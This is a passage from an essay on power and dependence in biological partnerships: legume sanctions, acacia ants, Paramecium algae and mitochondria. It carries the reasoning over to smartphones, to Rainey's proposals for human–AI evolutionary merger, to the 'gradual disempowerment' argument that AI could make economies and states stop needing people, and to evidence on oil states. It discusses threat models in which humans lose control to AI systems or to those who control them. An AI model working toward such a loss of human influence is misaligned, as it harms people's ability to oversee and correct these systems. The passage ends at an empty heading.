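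Suppose a nodule uses 3 units of the plant's energy and supplies nitrogen worth 10. If the bacteria stop fixing nitrogen, the plant saves 3 units by shutting the nodule down. It would do so even if this didn't change how bacteria behave. Weyl and colleagues call this partner fidelity feedback, and the same mechanism probably keeps leafcutters' fungus productive. If the bacteria only slack off and supply nitrogen worth 5, the nodule still yields 2 units more than it uses, so the plant would lose by shutting it down. An employer might accept a loss like that and sack a mediocre worker to make the others work harder. Weyl and colleagues use "host sanctions" to mean punishing at a loss in this way, which in their model is unlikely to evolve from scratch.

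Both theories predict that idle bacteria will do badly, so the argon experiment can't distinguish between them. In *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011), Weyl's group describe a test that can, in which the plant gets plenty of nitrogen through the soil while the bacteria go on working. A plant that only compares what it gives the bacteria with what it gains from them will shut down these nodules too, whereas a plant that responds to cheating should leave them alone because the bacteria are still supplying nitrogen.

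*Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* (2025) reports an experiment on 280 plants of the legume *Lotus japonicus*. Each plant was grown with a nitrogen-fixing strain, a non-fixing mutant, both or neither, and with one of four nitrogen fertilisers or none. Unfertilised plants favoured the fixing strain. Fertilised plants did not favour either strain, and grew only miniature nodules with few bacteria. This fits the feedback theory, but the fertilised plants had fertiliser from the start, so they were limiting new nodules more than shutting down working ones.

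Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) came closer to the proposed test in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*. They let another legume form normal nodules for two weeks and then gave it a week of heavy fertiliser. They compared these nodules with others containing a non-fixing mutant or kept in argon. In all three cases, proteins involved in the partnership declined and proteins involved in defence against microbes increased. The plants therefore treated useful bacteria they no longer needed in a similar way to useless ones. The increase in defensive proteins does not necessarily show deliberate punishment, because a healthy nodule suppresses these defences so that bacteria can live in it, and they may return when the plant stops maintaining the nodule.

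In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026), the plants' treatment of a mediocre strain depended on which other strain was present. The mediocre strain fixed about 30% as much nitrogen as a good one. When it shared a plant with a strain that fixed nothing, the plant kept supporting it. When it shared a plant with the good strain, the mediocre strain's nodules contained far fewer nitrogen-fixing cells, and its other cells were smaller, a sign of starvation. Feedback can explain this as well, since carbon is worth taking away from a mediocre nodule only if a better one can use it. The plants discriminated less within a single nodule. When a good strain and a useless one shared a nodule, the plant treated both the same, so the good bacteria did worse because of the useless ones.

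After 28 days, the sanctioned nodules had no fewer cells that could still reproduce. In an earlier experiment, this population had collapsed by day 56. Someone who stopped counting after four weeks could have concluded that the sanctions had not harmed the bacteria.

The dispute is partly about words. Kiers and colleagues replied that the plant's response is an efficient way of distributing resources, and that any harm to the bacteria is a side effect. Weyl's group agreed with that description but said it was what they meant by feedback. When the question is who has control, halving a strain's reproduction counts as a sanction whether or not the response evolved to punish.

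The difference does matter when leaving a partner is costly. Feedback disciplines a partner only if dropping it brings an immediate benefit. Feedback doesn't help the hospital that can't afford to replace its poor records software, because keeping the software is always cheaper. To get better service later, the hospital would have to commit to accepting a loss now, for example by refusing to renew the contract. Feedback also gives a good partner no security, since a nitrogen source that takes less of the plant's resources can displace a strain that never reduced its supply.

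### Nectar that makes ants need more nectar

Legumes restrict what their partners get, and some acacias in Mexico and Central America may go further by changing what their partners can eat. These trees grow hollow thorns where ants nest, and they produce leaf nectar for the workers and small food bodies rich in protein and fat for the larvae. In return, the ants attack leaf-eating animals and competing plants. *Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants* notes that these guard ants never nest anywhere else. Other ant species also move into the trees and use the food and shelter without defending them.

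An acacia has some means of treating good and bad ant guards differently. Hernández-Zepeda, Razo-Belman and Heil (2018), in *Reduced Responsiveness to Volatile Signals Creates a Modular Reward Provisioning*, put jasmonic acid, a hormone involved in plants' response to insect damage, on three of the ten leaves on a branch. In *Acacia cornigera*, which houses guard ants permanently, only the treated leaves made more nectar. In a related species that just attracts passing ants, all ten leaves did. *A. cornigera* could give more nectar to the ants on one part of the tree without giving more to those elsewhere. But the experiment varied the hormone and not the ants' behaviour, so it did not establish that trees give bad guards less nectar.

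A tree may not need to monitor its ants to end up with ones that defend it. *Extrafloral-nectar-based partner manipulation in plant–ant relationships* (Grasso, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey in which defending ants occupied more than 90% of the acacias that offered generous rewards, while species that don't defend occupied half of those that offered less. One explanation is that the defenders make better use of plentiful nectar, become more active and aggressive on it, and drive the other species out.

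Animals have to split ordinary sugar, or sucrose, into two smaller sugars before they can absorb it, and they do this with an enzyme called invertase. The nectar of these acacias contains sugar that is already split. In 2014 Martin Heil and colleagues reported that the nectar also contains a protein, chitinase, that blocks invertase in the guard ants' guts. A young worker's first meal as an adult is normally this nectar, and according to Heil's group, it leaves her unable to digest sucrose, so she has to go on feeding from the tree.

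If this is right, the acacia creates the dependence from which it profits. Emerson described how a weaker party can regain balance by finding what it needs elsewhere, but the acacia removes that option in advance. The ant is still well fed and housed. Nepi, Grasso and Mancuso (2018), in *Nectar in Plant–Insect Mutualistic Relationships*, therefore describe such cases as mutualisms with a coercive component. To detect the coercion, an observer would have to compare what workers can digest before and after they first drink the nectar. Asking whether both sides are better off together would not reveal it, nor would measuring how much the ants lose without the tree.

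There is good, direct evidence that the protein can block the enzyme, because Heil's group saw this happen in fluid taken from ants' guts. But this is one group's finding about one partnership, and the protein may be in the nectar for another reason. Chitinases can attack fungi, and *Extrafloral Nectaries in Woody Plants* lists stopping microbes from spoiling the nectar among the functions of nectar proteins. The effect on the ants could be a by-product, much as Weyl's group suspect the legumes' punishments are. It is also unclear how much the protein adds to the ants' dependence, because they would need the tree for its thorns and food bodies even if they could digest any sugar they found.

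Ants can also manipulate plants. Nepi and colleagues describe ants that prune the flowering shoots of an African acacia, which makes the tree put more into housing and nectar and less into seeds. This may benefit the tree over its lifetime if the ants protect it well while it is young and a less destructive species later replaces them. *A symbiotic aphid selfishly manipulates attending ants via dopamine in honeydew* argues that when both partners manipulate each other for their own gain, each can come to depend more on the other. The relationship then looks more balanced than either partner's behaviour would suggest.

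### Cleaner fish and smartphones

In *Your smartphone is a parasite, according to evolution*, philosopher Rachael Brown and evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks apply this kind of reasoning to phones. They argue that phones began as useful partners and now feed on people's time, attention and personal information, for the benefit of technology companies and advertisers.

Phone users have been compared with the clients of cleaner fish. A cleaner fish eats parasites off larger fish, and both gain, but it can also cheat by biting healthy tissue. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* explains that client fish recognise cleaners that do this and avoid them. This policing helps to keep the relationship a mutualism. Brown says in *Smartphones* (2025), a news release from the Australian National University, that policing requires the host to be able to detect exploitation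 and respond to it.

Brown thinks phone users can't reliably detect exploitation or respond to it. Much of it is hidden from them, and they can't easily put the phone down because they have handed it tasks such as remembering and finding their way. The second claim is more convincing than the first. Many people know they spend longer on their phones than they want to, so they have detected at least part of the problem without solving it. It is much harder for them to see what companies do with their data. Detection and response can therefore fail separately, and telling users more would help only with the exploitation they can't see.

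"Parasite" is also a strong word, because in biology it implies that the host would be better off alone. Brown lists large benefits from phones, including for people with disabilities or diabetes, and says only that users and phones resemble hosts and parasites "at least some of the time". The relationship she describes is closer to that of the acacia and its ants, where one side gains from a dependence it helped to create and the other may still gain overall.

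Changing one thing at a time shows whether the argument is about phones at all. If someone deletes a social media app but keeps the phone, the endless scrolling stops, while the maps and the glucose monitor still work. If they open the same service on a laptop, the scrolling returns. The exploitation therefore comes from the service, and the company that runs it decides how it behaves. Brown similarly places the problem in the relationship between users and the companies competing for their attention, in ANU Reporter, the university's magazine. A phone by itself, like the carpenter's saw, doesn't push its owner to use it, but a company can redesign an app after people have bought or installed it, which no sawmaker can do to a saw.

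This also changes who would have to respond. A client fish punishes a cleaner by swimming away, which deprives the cleaner of a meal. A social media company is barely affected when one user leaves, and that user may lose touch with friends who stay. In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice can't reliably fix the relationship, because companies know so much more than their users. They want legal limits on addictive features and on the collection and sale of personal data, and give Australia's ban on social media for children as an example of collective action. That ban covers accounts on the platforms and doesn't stop children from owning phones.

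## Microbes captured by their hosts, and the argument that humans could follow

The green algae inside *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond dweller less than 0.15 millimetres long, cannot leave their host the way a client fish can swim away from a cleaner that bites it. The host encloses each alga in its own compartment and can digest it there. Several hundred algae live in each cell, supplying sugar and oxygen and receiving nitrogen in what looks like a fair trade. Biologists can separate the partners, grow each one alone and measure what it has lost, a withdrawal test that can rarely be run in both directions. Oddly, the host tends to depend more on the algae than they depend on it, even though the host controls them.

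### Growing the partners apart

*Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* (Minter, Lowe and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of five pairings, each a strain of *Paramecium* with the algae that naturally live in it. The researchers killed the algae in some hosts with chemicals and bright light, and burst other hosts with ultrasound to release the algae alive. They measured how fast hosts multiplied at seven light levels. Light made no difference to the growth of hosts without algae. Hosts with algae failed to grow in the dark, and grew faster as the light increased.

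In two of the five pairings, both partners could grow alone, and in one pairing neither could. In the other two, the algae could grow without the host, but the host could not grow without the algae. Minter and colleagues found no pairing in which only the algae were dependent. The sample is small, and some of the dependence may have evolved in the laboratory. Biologists had collected two of the three dependent pairings in 1990 and 1995, earlier than the two pairings in which both partners could grow alone, which they collected in 2006 and 2010.

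The algae benefit much less from living together. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) found in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* that as light increased, the partnership benefited the host more and harmed the algae more. In a later review, the same group reports that free algae multiplied faster than captive ones at every light level (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, 2019).

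The algae never grow faster inside the host because it limits how many it carries. In the dark they make no sugar and are a burden, so the host keeps few. It carries the most in dim light, when each alga makes only a little sugar. Bright light would help free algae multiply, but the host then keeps fewer because each one makes more sugar, and so it uses less nitrogen on them. A mathematical model of this exchange suggests that the host adjusts the number of algae to get the most carbon for its nitrogen, and captive algae do show signs of nitrogen shortage.

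The host enforces this largely by digestion. Each alga's compartment normally sits just under the host's outer membrane, and the host can detach the compartment and fill it with digestive enzymes (Jenkins 2024, *Mutualism on the edge*). If darkness or a chemical stops photosynthesis, the host eventually loses all its algae. Soybeans treat idle nodules similarly, though less harshly.

Digesting many algae at once also harms the host, because the algae release RNA that interferes with the host's own. Jenkins concludes that neither partner can gain complete control, and describes the relationship as a stalemate. That may overstate the algae's power. Getting rid of all of them would harm the host, much as stopping a project already under way may be expensive for a boss, but the host still sets their numbers from day to day.

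In two of the pairings, the host has the power even though it needs the algae and they don't need it. Emerson's equation predicts that the algae would have the power. But being able to live elsewhere gives a party power only if it can leave, and these algae can't. Nor can they withhold sugar to get more nitrogen.

Corals treat their algae in much the same way. According to Sørensen and colleagues, the algae double in number every 3 days when free but only every 70 to 100 days inside a coral, and they pass to it about 95% of what they make by photosynthesis.

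### What counts as living alone

In these experiments, free algae lived in fertilised water, which made survival easy. In *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival*, Okada, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025) instead removed all prey and nitrogen. In the light, hosts with algae survived for up to five weeks. Hosts without algae started dying at once, and all were dead by day 17. Free algae roughly doubled in the first week and then almost stopped growing, and by day 14 many were bleached or broken.

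The partners lasted longer together because the host kept eating some of the algae. This released nutrients that the remaining algae used to multiply, and the algae population stayed about the same size. Okada and colleagues call this farming. In the wild, the host may also protect its algae from predators and viruses. Lowe's group planned to add predators to the experiment to test part of this, according to the Microbiology Society's *Friends with benefits, or exploitation?*. The finding that algae never gain from living inside the host therefore holds for well-fed laboratory cultures, but may not hold in a pond with few nutrients.

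Another problem with the comparison is that a flask of free algae contains no *Paramecium* trying to swallow them. In a model Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann published in 1998, this threat is decisive. A host species catches members of a victim species. A free victim has to use some of its resources to defend itself, while a captured victim can save those resources but has to feed the host.

Suppose a victim would leave 10 offspring in a pond without captors, but only 6 in a pond with them, because defence uses up resources. Inside a captor it leaves 7, so it does better inside than outside, but only because the captors have made the outside worse. Natural selection can then favour victims that pass directly from a host cell to its daughter cells, which also suits the host because it no longer has to catch them. Once this has evolved, the victim finds it much harder to escape.

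As Sørensen and colleagues point out, the relation is now a mutualism by the usual definition, since each party does better by staying than by leaving. The victim would still have done best never to have met its captor. An observer who compares staying only with leaving would record the victim's gain of 1 and miss its loss of 3. To find the loss, the observer also needs a figure for how each party would do if the other did not exist. A firm that buys AI only because its competitors have bought it may be in the victim's position.

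Growing algae in a flask gives something like the figure of 10, whereas growing them outside a host but among hungry *Paramecium* would give the 6. Lowe's results therefore don't contradict the model, but they don't confirm it either.

### Infections that hosts came to need

Partnerships can also begin when the smaller party invades. Sørensen and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the family trees of 42 kinds of bacteria that now benefit their hosts. It suggests that 32 started as parasites and 9 as helpful partners, with one unclear.

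Kwang Jeon, a cell biologist, saw part of this happen. In 1966 rod-shaped bacteria infected amoebae in his laboratory. Many of the amoebae died and the rest grew slowly, but Jeon kept the survivors. Within a few years they had recovered and could no longer live without the bacteria. He showed this by putting a nucleus from the infected strain into an uninfected amoeba whose own nucleus he had removed. The new cell was viable only if he also added live bacteria.

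Removing the bacteria from these amoebae would show that the amoebae totally depend on them, although their ancestors a few years earlier did not need the bacteria. How much a party loses when separated from its partner may therefore reflect how much it has changed since the relationship began, rather than how much it gains from the partner.

It is unclear whether the smaller partners generally benefit. Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, combined studies of symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host) that help their hosts under at least some conditions. They expected the symbionts to do better with a host than without one, but found no significant difference. Only 11 studies, with 20 measurements in total, had made this comparison, and the results varied a lot. The analysis can't rule out a benefit, but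 it does mean that biologists have been calling many relationships mutualisms based on what the host gains.

### Who exploits whom

In *Paramecium*, the host exploits its symbionts. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, argue that when neither partner can live alone, it is more common for the symbionts to exploit the host. In their model, selection acts both within and between hosts. Within a host, symbionts that take more and give less multiply faster than the others, but hosts with such symbionts leave fewer offspring. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

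Suppose a small increase in a symbiont's generosity raises its host's reproduction by a fraction α and lowers its own by a fraction β. There are N hosts with K symbionts each, and m is the chance that a host picks up a symbiont from outside in a given generation. Symbionts evolve to give rather than take if

αN > β(2Nm + K).

The left side is the strength of selection among hosts, and the right side is the strength of selection among symbionts. Suppose α equals β and each host has 1,000 symbionts. If symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, m is 0, and selection favors generosity once there are more than 1,000 hosts. If m is 0.4, it takes more than 5,000 hosts. Once m reaches 0.5, meaning that half the hosts pick up a single newcomer each generation, no number of hosts is enough. A greedy symbiont that can move between hosts depends less on how well the host it harms does.

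Hosts in the model also evolve to take more from their symbionts. The two changes often cancel out, leaving the host no better off than before, although it still can't live without its partner. Lynch and colleagues mention the term "addictive symbiosis" for such relationships.

*Paramecium* fits the theory's exception because it passes its algae directly to its daughter cells. It can also digest algae, whereas a host in the model can't favour one symbiont over another. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is large because it leaves out the sanctions that legumes impose on unproductive nodules. Hosts with effective sanctions would presumably do better. The theory therefore applies best to hosts that can't tell good symbionts from bad, or can't act against the bad ones.

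### When two parties evolve as one

Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology thinks people and AI could one day merge as some microbes have. He starts from the conditions for natural selection, which acts on anything that varies, reproduces and passes on traits that affect its reproduction. Both individual bees and whole hives meet these conditions. Two partners become one evolving unit when the pairs themselves meet the conditions, which requires that pairs differ from one another and produce new pairs that resemble them.

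Something outside the partners can impose these conditions, so the partners need not have evolved to cooperate. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. His colleagues put equal amounts of both in each of 60 small wells, where an even mixture looks yellow. Every two days they selected the 30 yellowest wells, used each to start two new ones, and discarded the rest. After 35 rounds the mixtures were still yellow. When the researchers chose wells at random instead, the green strain took over every time because it grew faster.

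The bacteria in the yellow wells were evolving as communities only because somebody was sorting them. Rainey calls such an arrangement a scaffold. He expects that with enough time the strains would evolve ways of staying together without it.

Rainey then proposes a scaffold for people. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device, and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a new device for each child. Pairs of person and device would vary, reproduce when people had children, and pass on what the parents' devices had learned. The AI would not need to copy itself or enter anyone's genes. It would depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection to make people depend on it.

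One might say the same of a hammer passed from parent to child. Rainey accepts much of the comparison but replies that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two can adapt to each other much faster.

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, published an opinion article that presents a different picture. Its opening, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describes a single AI system that spreads through society without making copies of itself. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might supply reproduction and energy while AI acted as the information hub.

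Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, puts both pictures into a scheme with three routes:

- **AI that persists.** Companies retrain and update a system, so improvements accumulate, but it has no offspring. Rainey places today's large language models here. Such systems could affect which people have more children, but they would not make person and AI reproduce as a pair.
- **AI that reproduces.** Independent populations of AI systems copy themselves with variations and form partnerships with people. Their interests could diverge from ours, so Rainey thinks these partnerships would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners.
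- **AI that children inherit.** This is the device law, or some custom with the same effect. Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for a new kind of individual.

Today's AI systems don't reproduce independently, which rules out the route through reproducing AI for now, but inherited AI needs only a rule about copying and somebody to enforce it. Whoever wrote that rule would have selection control over everyone's devices. Rainey worried in 2023 that a state or a religious group could use that control to steer behaviour towards its own goals, and at that stage people would have lost control to other people.

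A more serious difficulty is that today's AI hardly passes from parent to child. A company supplies the same model to millions of households, so a teenager's AI resembles the neighbours' as much as the parents'. Saved conversations and personal settings differ between users, but they are a small part of the system. Without differences that run in families, selection can have little effect. In Lynch's terms, almost all the transfer is between hosts, which favours exploitation by the symbiont. The comparison is loose, because Lynch's model assumes that symbionts mutate and compete inside each host.

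Human generations are also slow, while AI companies replace their models every few months. At 25 years a generation, the 460 harvests that tough-eared cereals needed with a 1% advantage would correspond to 11,500 years, and the eight they needed with an 80% advantage would correspond to 200 years. People can come to rely on AI much sooner, but that reliance doesn't make them and their AI one evolving unit.

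Rainey has become more cautious. In 2023 he called such transitions "imminently realizable", but in 2026 he describes his analysis as speculative and says that AI which merely persists remains largely outside full individuality. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that the paper does not predict a merger but aims to clarify how one could be recognised. Such a merger would not necessarily produce a single mind, which *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats as a separate question that would need further conditions.

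### Firms that copy themselves

Businesses could avoid the problem of slow generations. They vary and compete but seldom reproduce. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt attributes this to the expense of training people and transferring an organisation's structure. If AI agents held a firm's knowledge and routines, its owners could copy the agents, hire new staff around them, and have a second firm much like the first. Schönfeldt calls these results preliminary, and they come from theory rather than from observing such firms.

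Rainey, who credits Schönfeldt for ideas on this point, goes further and suggests that if firms of this kind competed, those that produced the most faithful copies could become more common. He thinks these firms would probably choose, train and keep employees according to how well they complied with the AI's routines. Early harvesters selected tough-eared cereals without planning to, and in Rainey's example people could be selected in the same way.

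This probably wouldn't count as inheritance in the sense his theory requires. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* explains that in such a transition, selection comes to act mainly on the whole, and the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently. Employees, unlike liver cells, can still reproduce independently, and their children don't inherit their jobs. Fast-food chains already copy their routines into new branches with manuals and training courses, and few people would call a chain and its cooks a new organism. AI might make the copies cheaper and more exact, but that is a difference of degree.

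Whether or not a firm is an organism, people at work could lose influence without any change in their genes if copied firms outcompete others and keep only staff who comply. The owners would still decide whether to make another copy, and a court could stop them. To find out whether control had moved, one would have to see whether owners could change the routines, or refuse to copy a successful firm, without being driven out of business.

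### The mitochondrion

Rainey's warning about where a merger might lead is based on the origin of complex cells such as ours. Around two billion years ago, two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed a partnership. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Rainey concludes that the lineage that starts a merger will not necessarily direct it, so people could end up essential but subordinate, like mitochondria, even though they made AI.

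The example supports only part of this. Our cells can't do without mitochondria, yet the nucleus regulates them, so being indispensable doesn't bring control. The example doesn't show whether the party that started the merger lost control, because nobody knows which one started it. Rainey's 2023 article leaves open whether one cell engulfed the other or the other invaded. If the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, the party that started the merger also ended up directing it, as *Paramecium* does. The example fits Rainey's warning only if the bacterium invaded the archaeon.

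Lynch and colleagues think it may have been, and they also doubt the common view that enslaving the mitochondrion gave the host a large supply of energy. They cite evidence that many features of complex cells existed before mitochondria did. In their account, the partners came to depend on each other as each gave up functions to the other. The cell moved its energy production into the mitochondrion, and many of the mitochondrion's genes moved to the nucleus. Neither had to gain anything overall for this to become permanent. An organisation that hands a task to AI and then closes the department that did it could get stuck in the same way.

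A computer simulation suggests that the direction of control is not fixed at the start. In *Intracellular signaling in proto-eukaryotes evolves to alleviate regulatory conflicts of endosymbiosis*, von der Dunk, Hogeweg and Snel (2024) started ten populations in which one simple cell was forced to live inside another with an identical genome, and let them evolve. Three populations died out. In two of the seven survivors, the host came to control the symbiont's cell cycle, in one the symbiont came to control the host's, and in four each influenced the other. The most successful population was one in which the host had full control. Ten runs are too few to estimate how likely each outcome is, and the researchers warn that their results are unlikely to match what happened in nature.

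People currently decide which AI systems to build, copy and shut down, so people and AI are not starting out as equals. Rainey argues that having made AI would not protect us once selection acted on the two together. He doesn't show that we couldn't prevent such a merger, or set its terms while we still control selection.

Hochberg is calmer about the prospect. He told the institute that such a transition would not be "necessarily threatening", because many earlier ones involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. A more stable whole, however, doesn't restore autonomy to its parts. Mitochondria, for example, still can't live outside complex cells after some two billion years.

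## The gradual disempowerment argument and states that do not need their citizens' taxes

A cell that starved its mitochondria would harm itself, because it can't live without them. People have had some similar protection, because economies and governments depend on their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this protection bit by bit, even without a sudden jump in its abilities. CBS News brought the argument to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), describing the scenario in the headline as one that "may be the hardest to stop".

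### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and boycott companies. These institutions also can't run without human labour and thought, so they have a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content even without deliberate pressure. This reliance is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

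Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee mostly to earn a living, and customers can buy it because they earn a living too. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. As long as companies need workers, workers have money, and companies make what people with money want.

Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers. A state that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants a loyal army can't treat the soldiers' families too badly. Even a dictator relies on police who could refuse an order. The limit on culture is cruder, in that an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, much as a symbiont that passes only from parent to offspring suffers when it harms its host.

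This first premise is too simple. Plantation owners needed their slaves and used violence to stop them from leaving. Like the algae in *Paramecium*, people gain nothing from being needed if they can't refuse to work, pay or obey. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while depending on people. They claim only that this dependence limited how bad things could get, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

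### What happens when the need goes away

If AI can do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people, companies no longer have to pay people for it. Wages shrink, so people have less influence as customers. Strikes achieve little if employers can replace strikers by running more copies of a program. A government that taxes AI profits loses less if its citizens are poor or badly educated. With automated surveillance and weapons, it also depends less on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. An ideology that spreads between AI systems can survive without healthy human believers.

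People could choose to keep humans in these roles, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that doing so would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A company whose staff check every decision would lose business to a faster one that lets AI decide. A government that kept people in charge of its defence would worry about rivals that didn't. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalents for AI. People who think a job will soon disappear don't train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives employers another reason to automate.

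Losing influence in one area then makes it harder for people to keep it in others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government replaces the lost wages with a monthly payment. Citizens now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If it later ignores or mistreats them, they have no taxes or labour to withhold, and it can threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic remedy has made citizens' welfare depend on the state staying benevolent. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising to protect it.

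People can lose influence in this way without becoming poor. In the milder version, relative disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues call it, people are richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces or the state does. In the absolute version, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining it.

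### Whose need is falling

The argument implies that mutual dependence protects people. It becomes dangerous when the economy and the state need people less, while people's need for them stays high or rises. Suppose that today the economy and the state would lose 90% of their output if people withdrew, and that people would lose 90% of their living standard without the economy and the state. Suppose also that AI later does most of the work.

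| | Loss to the economy and state | Loss to people | Mutual dependence (sum) | Power imbalance (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 90 | 90 | 180 | 0 |
| After most work is automated | 10 | 95 | 105 | 85 |

The figure for people's dependence has hardly changed. A survey of how much people rely on AI, or on the services it runs, would find a small increase and probably cause little alarm. Nearly all the change is in how much the other side depends on people, and by Emerson's relation that dependence is the source of people's power over it.

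Refusing to use AI does not protect people from becoming less needed. A bookkeeper who never uses a chatbot still loses bargaining power when her clients can do without her, and loses a little more as a citizen when the government can do without her taxes.

### Governments that live on oil

No economy yet runs without people, but some governments have operated for decades with little tax revenue from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states. They rely on income from abroad, usually from oil, that only a small part of the population helps to produce. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several others have at times received more than half their government revenue from oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as a partial preview of what AI could do.

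The usual explanation starts with a ruler's need for taxes, which must come from people who can hide their money, move it or refuse to pay. Forcing each of them is expensive, so it may be cheaper to offer taxpayers a say in government in return for paying willingly. Once they have a parliament, they can use it to ask for more power. A ruler with oil revenue can skip this bargain. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, adds that oil money can also pay for favours to possible opponents and for stronger security forces. And a country can get rich from oil without the social changes, such as wider education, that often precede democracy.

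Historians have used the link between taxes and parliaments to explain how representation arose in England and France. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues instead that representation emerged where the state was already strong, not where a weak state had to bargain for money. Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxation there had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

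More recent cases fit the theory better. When foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in Jordan in the 1980s, pressure for political representation grew. Kato and colleagues (2019) studied value-added tax, a tax on purchases, in 143 developing countries between 1960 and 2007, and concluded that it had helped bring about democracy. They think this is because people notice the tax and ask what they are getting for it.

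### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, allowing for other possible causes such as the influence of Islam. The more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities, such as crops, did not. The theory would predict this difference, because farming employs many people and the proceeds mostly go to private sellers rather than to the government.

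Such comparisons can mislead, because countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways that no one has measured. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They studied 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In eight, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19, the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. A statistical model of 163 countries also showed no sign that oil harmed democracy.

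Haber and Menaldo saw oil states become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s and took this as evidence that oil did no harm. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that countries without oil became much more democratic in the same years. The oil states' gains therefore don't show that oil was harmless.

The other problem was the long period studied. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and until the late 1960s a few Western companies took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated contracts and nationalised the industry. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil weakens democracy by freeing governments from relying on taxes, it should do so only once governments receive the money. Andersen and Ross therefore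 compared the yearly chance of a country becoming a democracy before and after 1980, using two thresholds for oil income per person.

| Years | Below $100 | $100 or more | Below $500 | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Up to 1980, oil made no difference to a country's chance of becoming a democracy. After that, the yearly chance was less than half as high in countries with oil as in those without, and about a fifth as high in the major producers. If these yearly chances had stayed the same throughout the 22 years from 1981, a country below the $100 threshold would have had a 56% chance of becoming a democracy at some point, compared with 29% for a country above it and 15% for a major producer.

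The timing of the change is better evidence for the theory than the gap alone, because a country's religion, climate and colonial past were much the same in 1990 as in 1960. But Andersen and Ross say they lack reliable enough data on nationalisation to show that it was the cause. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An extra $2,600 or so of yearly oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by nearly 5 if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explained about 3% of the variation in scores among the producers after 1984, so most of the variation had other causes.

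The dispute continues, though more of the evidence now favours Andersen and Ross. Ranjit Lall (2017) repeated the analysis with a better method for handling missing data and reached their conclusion. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, judged that there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. However, *Correcting the Resource Curse* reports a challenge, based on the history of the Arabian Peninsula, that the data include only the states that survived. If oil helped small monarchies stay independent while neighbours absorbed similar ones without oil, nearly all the surviving monarchies would have oil, even if it had never stopped any of them from becoming a democracy.

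### From oil to AI

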